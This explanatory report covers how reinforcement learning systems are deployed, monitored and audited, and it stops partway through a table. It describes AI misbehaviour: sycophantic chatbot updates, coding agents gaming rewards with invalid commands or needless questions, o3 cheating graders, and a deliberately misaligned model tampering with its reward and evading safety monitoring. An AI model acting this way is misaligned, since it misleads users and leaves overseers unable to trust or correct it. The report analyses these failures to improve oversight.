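# Risks of reinforcement learning decision systems deployed without trained human monitoring

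## How reinforcement learning systems make decisions, and where they are used

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward over time. The reward is a number that stands in for what the system's owners want, such as fares collected or minutes of video watched. RL first became widely known through board games and video games. Companies now use it to match drivers with passengers, choose which videos to suggest or set ad bids, and AI developers use it to train chatbots and software agents.

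A deployed reinforcement learning (RL) system may take thousands of actions a minute under a rule that no person wrote. If it starts to do harm, somebody has to notice and stop it. A trained monitor is a person who knows the subject and the specific system, and who has the authority to judge and stop the system's decisions. How much a monitor can do depends first on how the system makes decisions and how much of the business it controls.

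### States, actions, rewards and policies

Barto's short reference article *Reinforcement Learning* describes a loop that runs in time steps. At each step, the system receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes one of the actions available in that state. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The system learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of choosing each possible action in each state.

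Training adjusts the policy so that it brings in more reward, but "more" needs a definition, because an action that pays well now can spoil what comes later. The quantity that training tries to increase is therefore the return, the total reward collected from some moment on, usually with later rewards counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, three successive rewards of 10 count as 10, 9 and 8.1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

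Engineers usually choose the discount factor γ, which determines how far ahead the system plans. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the effective horizon of a discounted problem as about 1/(1 − γ) steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers two systems at the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba that both worked in daily steps. A pricing system on the Tmall shopping site used a γ of 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 days. A system that promoted newly listed items on Taobao, another Alibaba site, used a γ of 0.5, which gives a horizon of about two days.

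Many RL methods also estimate a value for each state, which is the return the system can expect from that state onward. Early systems stored these values, or the policy itself, in a table. A table is impractical when there are too many possible states to list, so deep RL replaces it with a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers. The network gives an output even for states that never appeared in training, but nobody can read its decision rule directly, as they could with a table.

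### The difference from learning with labeled examples

*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to diagnose patients from CT scans. This is supervised learning, because the training data pairs each scan with the right answer, in this case an expert's diagnosis. Anyone can test the program by giving it new scans that experts have already diagnosed and counting its mistakes.

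RL has no such answer key. The reward rates the action the system took but, as Barto stresses, does not reveal which action would have been best. The only direct way to learn whether another action would have earned a higher reward is to try it, so RL systems have to explore, sometimes taking actions that look worse based on what they have learned so far. When a good result follows a long series of actions, it's not obvious which of them contributed to it.

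The other difference is that an RL system's actions change the situations it faces next. A dispatch system that sends a driver to the suburbs has one fewer driver downtown twenty minutes later, whereas diagnosing one patient's scan does not alter the next patient's scan. Facebook's engineers built a check for this into Horizon, their platform for building RL systems. According to Rawat, the tool first tests whether anything in the recorded states helps predict the next state. If nothing does, the problem has no sequential structure to learn from, and RL adds nothing to ordinary supervised learning. Facebook's phone notifications did have that structure, since much of the value of sending or withholding one shows up long afterward.

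This means a person checking the system can rarely tell whether a single decision is right or wrong by looking at it alone. Sending a driver past a nearby passenger to a farther one might be an error, or it might be the first step in a good plan.

### A worked case: ride dispatch at DiDi

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, has published one of the fuller accounts of RL in live use. Before RL, a typical dispatcher gathered open requests and free drivers over a short interval, then paired them to keep total pickup distance low. That works well for the next few minutes but ignores where the drivers end up. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022) added a learned estimate of each location's value.

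The state is the driver's location, recorded as a small area of the city. The action is to offer the driver a particular trip, and the reward is the fare. The system keeps a table with one number for every area, V(s), which estimates the discounted fares that a driver in area s can expect to collect from then on. All the numbers start at zero. When the dispatcher proposes a trip from area s to area s′ for a fare r, the table changes as follows:

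V(s) ← V(s) + α [ p (r + γV(s′)) + (1 − p) γV(s) − V(s) ]

Here p is the probability that neither the driver nor the passenger cancels the trip, and α sets how far one observation can move the estimate. In an invented example, the driver's area has a value of 20, the destination has a value of 25, the fare is 8, γ is 0.9, p is 0.8 and α is 0.1. If the trip goes ahead, it is worth 8 + 0.9 × 25 = 30.5. If it is canceled, the driver is still in the old area, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. The probability-weighted average is 28, so the estimate for the driver's area moves a tenth of the way from 20 to 28 and becomes 20.8. If the driver sits idle instead, the estimate falls to 19.8.

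The probability p comes from a separate model trained on past trips. The update happens before anyone knows whether the passenger canceled, so the table learns partly from predictions. Using real outcomes would have required a fast and reliable feed of completed and canceled trips, which the engineers judged impractical.

The values then enter the matching. For every pair of a driver and a request that it considers, the system computes a weight:

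weight = p × [ a × fare + b × (γV(s′) − V(s)) − c × penalty ]

The penalty covers business concerns such as a long pickup distance. The system rescales the fare, the change in location value and the penalty to between 0 and 1, and a, b and c set how much each counts. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method from 1955, then finds the set of pairings with the largest total weight.

The middle term lets the system account for what happens after the trip. Suppose the same driver, in the area worth 20, could take either the trip above or one that pays 10 but ends in an area worth 15. If we leave out the rescaling, the weights and the risk of cancellation, the better-paid trip scores 10 + 13.5 − 20 = 3.5. The lower-paid trip scores higher, at 8 + 22.5 − 20 = 10.5, because it ends in a more valuable area.

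Matching runs every two seconds. The table updates run every ten seconds, each covering five rounds of matching, and they run on separate machinery so that the slower calculation never delays a passenger. Because the policy keeps changing while it is in use, this is called continual learning, whereas a frozen policy stays as it was when training ended.

DiDi tested a limited version for two weeks in five cities, switching between the RL dispatcher and its standard short-sighted one every three hours. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues report that total driver income rose by 1.342% overall. The cities differed a good deal:

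| City | Change in driver income | Share of recorded samples |
|---|---|---|
| City I | +1.977% | 36% |
| City II | +1.255% | 50% |
| City IV | +0.279% | 8% |
| City V | −0.739% | 4% |
| City VI | +0.145% | 2% |

The overall figure weights each city by its volume, so two large cities account for nearly all of it. The unweighted average of the five cities is about 0.6%. In City V, the share of requests that drivers accepted and the share that ended in a completed trip also fell, each by a little over 0.8%. The researchers suspect that where drivers and passengers are sparse, sending the nearest car is already close to optimal. The results have no error margins, so City V's loss may be noise, but if it was real, someone who followed only the overall figure would have missed it.

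In late December 2021, DiDi made the system its main dispatcher in one large city outside China. A comparison with 36 other cities suggested that an undisclosed mix of performance measures improved by about 5.3%, but the team warned that it was too soon after the launch to draw a firm conclusion.

### Where RL is in live use

DiDi is fairly typical of what Rawat found in a survey of field uses published in March 2026. The survey leaves out robotics and game-playing, and counts a use as confirmed only if there is documentation of what the learned part controlled and how anyone measured the effect. Few uses pass. Nearly all come from a handful of very large technology companies, and in most of them RL supplies one narrow component of a system that already existed:

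| Use | What the learned part sets | What the rest of the system does | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | A short list of candidate videos | Pools it with other lists, ranks the videos and builds the page | Watch time up 0.85% on the previous version |
| Facebook notifications | Send or drop | Holds the sending rate near its earlier level | More user activity, no figure |
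| Alibaba search ads | One bidding parameter per hour | Prices every ad shown in that hour | Purchases per unit of cost up 13% |
| DiDi dispatch | The value of each location | Matches drivers to requests | Driver income up 1.342% |
| Hotels of China Lodging Group | The average discount | Divides rooms among types of customer | Revenue per available room up 11.8% in five hotels |
| YouTube video compression | The compression level of each frame | Does the rest of the encoding | About 4% fewer bits |

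Meta's ad bidding fits the same pattern, since RL only tunes the settings of an existing bidding rule. So does a trial in two commercial buildings, where RL recommended settings to the existing cooling controls. Lyft also uses RL to match drivers and riders (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, 2023). A newer system, *SalesLoop* (2026), ranks sales leads for a company's sales staff. In a 160-day live test, it brought gains of 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in another. The smaller gain was only just statistically significant.

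Companies have practical reasons for giving RL a limited role. The existing system usually works well and reflects years of business knowledge, and live experiments with real customers cost money. Staff acceptance also matters. The hotel chain let RL set only an average discount because its managers already thought in those terms and would not have acted on a room allocation they could not explain.

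Using reinforcement learning for only a narrow component limits what can go wrong. At DiDi, for example, no error in the learned value table could make the dispatcher charge a passenger twice. But a narrow component can still have a large effect. When DiDi's researchers tuned the matching weights for City I in a simulator, the best setting lowered the weight on the fare from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end, and raised the weight on location value from 0.57 to 0.992. Under that setting, the learned table almost entirely determines the matches by late evening, even though a conventional algorithm still does the matching. A monitor who checked only that algorithm would miss errors in the table.

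Tmall is an exception to this pattern. Since 2025, an RL policy has set the replenishment orders for all of its products, more than 100,000 of them across about twenty main warehouses. Each order still follows a classical formula, which subtracts the stock already on hand or on its way from a target level the policy has learned. In field experiments that began in 2018, Tmall also used RL to set the actual prices of thousands of products. These cases show that companies can give RL a broader role than the narrow components they have mostly chosen to deploy and publish about.

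### Training-only uses, and simulations called "real-world"

Some of the best-known uses of RL involve no live learning. OpenAI applied RL to ChatGPT before its release, so users interacted with a frozen policy. Google's AlphaChip uses RL to place components on a chip layout one at a time, with a single reward for the quality of the finished layout, which then goes through normal chip design and manufacture. Rawat separates both from systems like DiDi's, which seems right when considering evidence about live control. The two differ in how people can check them. Engineers can inspect a chip layout for as long as they like before anyone builds it, while a language model keeps producing new outputs after release, including actions if it works as an agent with software tools.

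The phrase "real-world" can also be misleading. Gazi and colleagues cite as a recent real-world success a system that beat champion human players at Gran Turismo, a car-racing simulator. Rawat found many papers described as "real-world" whose results came only from simulators or from replaying old data. One much-cited study of stock trading used a year and a half of real market records, but its policy never placed a live order. The size of the reported gain is a rough clue to whether a system was tested live. In tests against live controls, RL mostly improves results by between a fraction of a percent and a few percent (the hotel and Alibaba ad results are high for the group), whereas the simulated and replayed cases show gains from tens of percent to over a hundred percent.

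Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* that most studies in their field are done only in simulation. They examine one that tested its policy in the heating network of a research factory in Germany. The policy ran stably there but did significantly worse than it had in simulation, even though in a two-day check the simulator's totals for electricity and gas had come within 6% and 5% of the measured ones.

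The surveys disagree about whether RL is used in healthcare. Rawat lists no confirmed use, while Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials in which RL decided, for example, whether to send a health prompt to a patient's phone. Since Rawat counts the two-building cooling trial, the health trials probably belong on the list too. Whittlestone and colleagues name Google's data-center cooling as an application of deep RL, but Rawat does not count it without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a company uses RL or who monitors it.

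### Audit, monitoring and approval

An audit is an examination, before or after use, of what a system does and whether it meets stated requirements. Monitoring means watching a system in use to detect trouble and act on it. At DiDi, an auditor might use the two weeks of results from City V to work out whether drivers there lost money and why. A monitor would be watching cancellations in City V this afternoon, with the power to switch the city back to the old dispatcher. Even a thorough audit of those results wouldn't help this afternoon's drivers. But someone watching live figures is unlikely to notice that a small city has been doing slightly worse for two weeks, which an audit could find.

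The human role in these decisions also varies. Whittlestone and colleagues observe that most AI in use when they wrote supported decisions that a doctor, lawyer or broker was making anyway, so oversight could mean keeping a human "in the loop" who could intervene in every decision. This arrangement suits slow systems. The hotel chain's policy chose among three discount levels at ten points before each night and fitted in a table that managers could read, so a manager could reasonably approve each choice.

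No person could approve each match at DiDi before it takes effect, because the matcher evaluates more than 800 possible pairings a second in peak hours. Whittlestone and colleagues list other options for fast systems. People can monitor the system as it runs and step in when necessary, review decisions afterward, or build in limits at the design stage, such as an automatic shutdown that alerts a person when some measure passes a threshold. They doubt that these will always be enough. They give the example of an RL system that constantly adjusts a building's energy use. Its decisions may be too many and too small to review even afterward, and the system may be too opaque for anyone to spot a mistake in time. They leave open whether a shutdown threshold is adequate oversight in such a case, or whether the owners should delay deployment until better oversight exists.

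Continual learning makes both jobs harder. A copy of DiDi's value table would be out of date ten seconds after an auditor made it. To explain an odd assignment, the auditor would need the table, weights and cancellation estimates that were in use at that moment, and would have them only if the engineers had decided in advance to keep them.

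## Rewards that rise while outcomes get worse

Good records help an auditor only if they contain something besides the reward, which is an easily measured proxy for a goal that usually isn't easy to measure. DiDi's value table, for example, learns from fares, but the company also needs to keep its drivers and passengers. Under ordinary dispatching, higher fares may well accompany better retention. Training then reinforces whatever raises fares, including dispatching choices that may not improve retention or may even reduce it.

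Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing the intended task. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how models learn from rewards, connects it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a formal version that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

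J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

Here J is the expected return, first under the proxy and then under the reward the owners care about. Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return but lowers the return the owners care about. The definition is strict because a single such pair makes the proxy hackable, even if training would never arrive at it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

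Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The reward is quality plus w times user approval, where w is a weight that engineers choose. All the numbers here are invented:

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward if w = 0.3 | Reward if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

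The flattering answer earns more reward when w is above 0.4, because 0.6 + 0.9w is then greater than 0.8 + 0.4w. Below 0.4, training favors candor, and the engineers can't tell from the chatbot's answers that w is close to the threshold.

With w at 0.5, training moves the chatbot from candor to flattery. Its reward rises from 1.00 to 1.05 and approval more than doubles, while quality falls by a quarter. A dashboard that charts only reward and approval will show only improvement. Adding users or running a longer test would make those two figures more precise, but they would still rise while quality fell. To see the drop in quality, someone has to chart it separately, using a measure that does not depend on whether users liked the answer.

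### Meta's test with heart reactions

Meta ran a similar experiment on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network, called a reward model, to predict how likely a reply from the Meta AI chatbot was to get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. They chose this reaction partly because people who gave more hearts early on were more likely to still be active a week or two later. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

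| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot learned to end conversations with a goodbye because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

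Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a 28% increase raises the count from roughly 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The chatbot's manner also changed for the users who didn't give hearts.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which live users gave hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block bad releases, alongside separate checks on helpfulness and accuracy, and they warn that used alone it would mostly capture positive tone. That warning matters more than the correlation, which only shows that the model predicts hearts well. The team spotted the goodbyes by reading replies, a method they concede does not scale. In their introduction, they credit the training with up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety," which is hard to reconcile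 with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same kind of failure in a released product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

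OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains ChatGPT's models by RL. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memories of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the invented example, this would correspond to w passing 0.4. OpenAI's account doesn't include the actual weights or a test of the update without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed.

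Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did a small A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that users in that test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though avoiding it was one of OpenAI's published rules for its models and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

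OpenAI also had experienced model designers who knew its rules for model behavior well talk to the new version at length. Some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few testers' impressions against the update's good scores and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call."

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault before release. In either case, the testers knew the subject and the system but lacked the authority to stop it, which a trained monitor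 also needs.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI could check hundreds of signals before a release and argues that engineers naturally trust measurements over a gut feeling. Lambert describes the temptation fairly, but the measurements were less independent than their number suggests. OpenAI's A/B tests track, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had been trained on those same clicks, so a good result on that measure was close to guaranteed. The testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that did not depend on the signals used in training.

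The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. Complaints started right away. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

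The company promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

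Only the first promise would have changed the outcome in April. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) observed that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, so the rollback fixed less than it appeared to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the same of the model in a post about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

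### Harm to users

The public evidence about the April update consists mainly of replies that users posted online. Georgetown Law lists reports that ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea, supported a user's decision to stop taking medication and told another user they were a divine messenger. Some people were deliberately testing it. Such replies could hurt someone who acted on them, but neither Georgetown Law nor the *Times* investigation ties a particular injury or death to the few days the update was live.

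The serious cases involve ChatGPT over a longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the update came out, and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI, which acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. By late November, the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

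It is hard to say how much of this ChatGPT caused. Reporters gathered the cases one by one, and nobody knows how these people would have fared without a chatbot. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), mental health experts treated such stories as troubling anecdotes that call for proper study. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already lonely or unwell may simply use a chatbot more. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this estimate doesn't identify the cause either.

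The evidence is so thin partly because OpenAI was not collecting it. When the crises began, its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

### Reward hacking in production training

Besides flattering the people who give feedback, a system can raise its reward by exploiting the code that turns its behavior into a score. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of real users and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two reward hacks that resulted from this training. In one, Composer learned to issue invalid commands to its software tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded any example with an invalid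 command, so those examples couldn't lower its reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the other hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made to a user's code. Someone reading one of those questions would probably have thought it sensible. The engineers caught the problem when monitoring showed a steep fall in the share of replies that contained an edit, and they changed the reward.

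Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacks are more common in live training but also more likely to be caught, since users who need working code will complain. They acknowledge that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether code runs, but someone told that a bad plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up and not learn that it is bad until much later.

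Even a small, misdirected reward can change a model's behavior beyond the setting where it was applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit came from a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored replies with either word higher than other replies to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. Yet the habit also grew in replies without that personality, where the reward had never applied. No evaluation had flagged it. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the two words asked for a count of them. By the time OpenAI found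 the cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI classes as a reward hack. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million past conversations and concludes, in hindsight, that replaying such conversations with GPT-5.1 would have exposed the habit before release. The method cannot measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A later OpenAI safety report, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, includes a specific test for this behavior.

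How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks the rate was about 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks.

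A lower rate of cheating could mean that the models now try to do the task, or that they have become better at working out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a way to tell these apart. They took several snapshots of o3 from a training run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards one style of Python code while someone else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers another, and the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows only the user's preference, both copies should use the style the user prefers, so the difference between the copies shows how far the model follows the grader.

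That difference tended to grow from the early snapshots to the late ones. It stayed near zero when the documents put two authorities other than the grader in conflict. The method also gave sensible results on an open model whose habits the researchers already knew. The model's score on this measure rose from 33 points to 86 after it was trained to hack rewards. In another test, the late o3 snapshot had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and whether it kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

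In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Anthropic model on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to cheat, and in simulated tests it behaved much worse, including tampering with its own reward and trying to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic normally works to find and close such loopholes, so the experiment shows what unchecked reward hacking can lead to, but not how common that is. When a test had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving, the same model appeared well behaved, and the researchers found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioral tests that anything was wrong with it.

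## Why testing a trained policy can miss dangerous behavior

A behavioral test shows how a policy acts only in the situations the test includes. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat, for example, looked well behaved in tests where it had nothing to gain from cheating. To find out how a policy will act in other situations, an auditor can try to read its decision rule or run many more tests. But neural networks are hard to read, and if a policy misbehaves only in rare states, finding the misbehavior can take an impractical number of trials.

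### Parameters that do not read as reasons

Unlike DiDi's table, a neural network has no entries to look up. It multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer. Each parameter contributes to many decisions, and no single parameter stands for a reason such as "a pedestrian is close."

An auditor with a complete copy of the network can compute its action in any given state, but still has to know which states to test.

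*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extracts rules from networks that play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. These networks reduce four screen images to 16 numbers and choose a move from those. One rule is to take action 7 if number 13 is above 0.81, number 7 is at most 1.97 and number 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone can apply this rule, but because the numbers have no labels, no one can tell from it whether the policy was fleeing a ghost or chasing a pellet.

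### Equal returns, different behavior

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running right had earned the same reward in training, so the scores could not show which goal the agent had learned.

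Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in new conditions the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. They argue that it may be more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent can do more damage. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This fix is easy, but developers must first think of moving the coin.

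A follow-up, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), separates levels where the right and wrong goals lead to the same behavior from levels where they conflict. Policies from nearly every training setup scored high on the first kind, even when they pursued the wrong goal on the second. An auditor who tested only on the first kind would therefore have approved policies that pursued the wrong goal.

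Policies can be even harder to tell apart. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi through five jobs without running out of fuel. Instead of sampling test runs, they used formal verification, which here meant computing everything each policy could do in every state it could reach. They found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished. They then gave five of these networks more jobs:

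| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The percentages are the probability of completing every job. No amount of testing on five jobs could have distinguished these policies, because they all performed the same on that task. The networks learned by imitating an expert rather than by RL, and the expert's examples covered only the five-job task, so their failures on longer tasks are unsurprising. It matters more to an auditor that the policies differ so much at seven jobs, where one always finishes and two never do.

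### How many tests it takes to find a rare difference

The taxi policies differed only outside the task they had learned. A policy can also misbehave within its normal task, in a state so rare that tests are unlikely to reach it. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of tests an auditor would need in such a case.

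In the example, a starting point leads at random to one of M branches. At each step along a branch, the policy takes action 0 or action 1. Both earn the same reward, so every policy is optimal. Each of the M candidate policies takes action 1 on its own branch and action 0 on all the others. The auditor knows all this but doesn't know which candidate is in use. They may name any state and see exactly what the policy would do there.

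After n such queries, the probability that the auditor identifies the policy is at most

(n + 1) / M

With 1,000,000 branches and 10,000 queries, this is 10,001 / 1,000,000, or about 1%. To reach 90%, the auditor would need 899,999 queries.

The proof relies on each query checking only one branch. If the policy takes action 0 there, the auditor can rule out that branch but learns nothing about which of the others is unusual, so no unchecked branch is a better choice for the next query than any other. Ten thousand queries cover at most 10,000 branches, and the chance that the unusual branch is among them is 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the auditor has to guess among at least 990,000 equally likely candidates. The chance of reaching that point and then guessing right is 0.99 × 1/990,000, or one in a million, which is the "+ 1" in the formula. Choosing queries at random doesn't help, since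 a random strategy is a mixture of fixed strategies and the bound applies to each of them.

Auditing is harder still if the auditor sees only one sampled action at a time instead of the policy's exact probabilities. Suppose a policy normally chooses each of two actions half the time, but at one of 64 places it may choose one of them 52% of the time. Detecting whether such a place exists takes on the order of 160,000 samples, or about 40,000 if the figure is 54%.

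A branch that is rare in testing may come up often in use. If a system ran this million-branch process a thousand times a minute, it would enter the unusual branch about once every 17 hours.

### When auditing is easier

The bound is low only if there are many candidates and each query reveals little about them. If each query can expose up to b of M candidates, an auditor who makes n queries succeeds with probability at most (nb + 1)/M. If b is 100 in the example above, 10,000 queries could expose all million candidates, so the bound no longer rules out success.

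Shihab and colleagues describe a case where auditing is easy despite many candidates. An agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid between opposite corners, and 3,432 routes are tied for shortest. An auditor can identify the agent's route with 14 queries by asking at each square where it goes next, and the first answer eliminates half the routes.

The word "exponentially" in the title means that the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to label the candidates. A million candidates take about 20 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of queries. The number of queries therefore grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. A computer can easily query a copy of a small network a million times. The bound becomes a serious obstacle when each query requires a slow live trial, or when there are vastly more than a million possible triggers, as there may be with camera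 images or conversations.

An auditor who is given a list of candidate behaviors and a set of states that distinguishes them needs to check only those states. In the million-branch example, the auditor must still check nearly every branch, but in other cases the auditor could check far fewer states because a few are enough to tell the candidates apart. Shihab and colleagues do not claim that anyone can produce such a list efficiently in general.

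Developers can also penalize a new policy during training for behaving differently from a reference policy they have already audited. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes, a strong enough penalty left only the reference route. The auditor then has little to search for, but any fault in the reference policy carries over to the new one.

The bound applies to auditors who test a policy from outside, one state at a time. It does not cover formal verification like that of Gross and colleagues, which requires a precise model of the environment. It also does not show how often real systems contain hidden rare behavior. Shihab and colleagues also measured policies trained to steer a simulated robot through a maze, but they planted the unusual behavior themselves. They calculated that, with 20 places to check, finding a small change in the robot's action would take on the order of 1,000 samples,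 while finding one five times as large would take about 40.

### Six audit questions with different answers

An auditor may try to avoid this search by summarizing a policy as a set of rules. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested how much an auditor can establish from such a summary. Liu trained eight agents on each of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum. For the pole task, Liu divided each of four measurements into four ranges, giving 256 conditions. A condition became a rule if an agent had taken the same action in it at least eight times and at least 70% of the time.

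Liu then asked six separate questions, and the agents passed some and failed others:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the log match what the agent did? | Yes, every recorded step replayed exactly |
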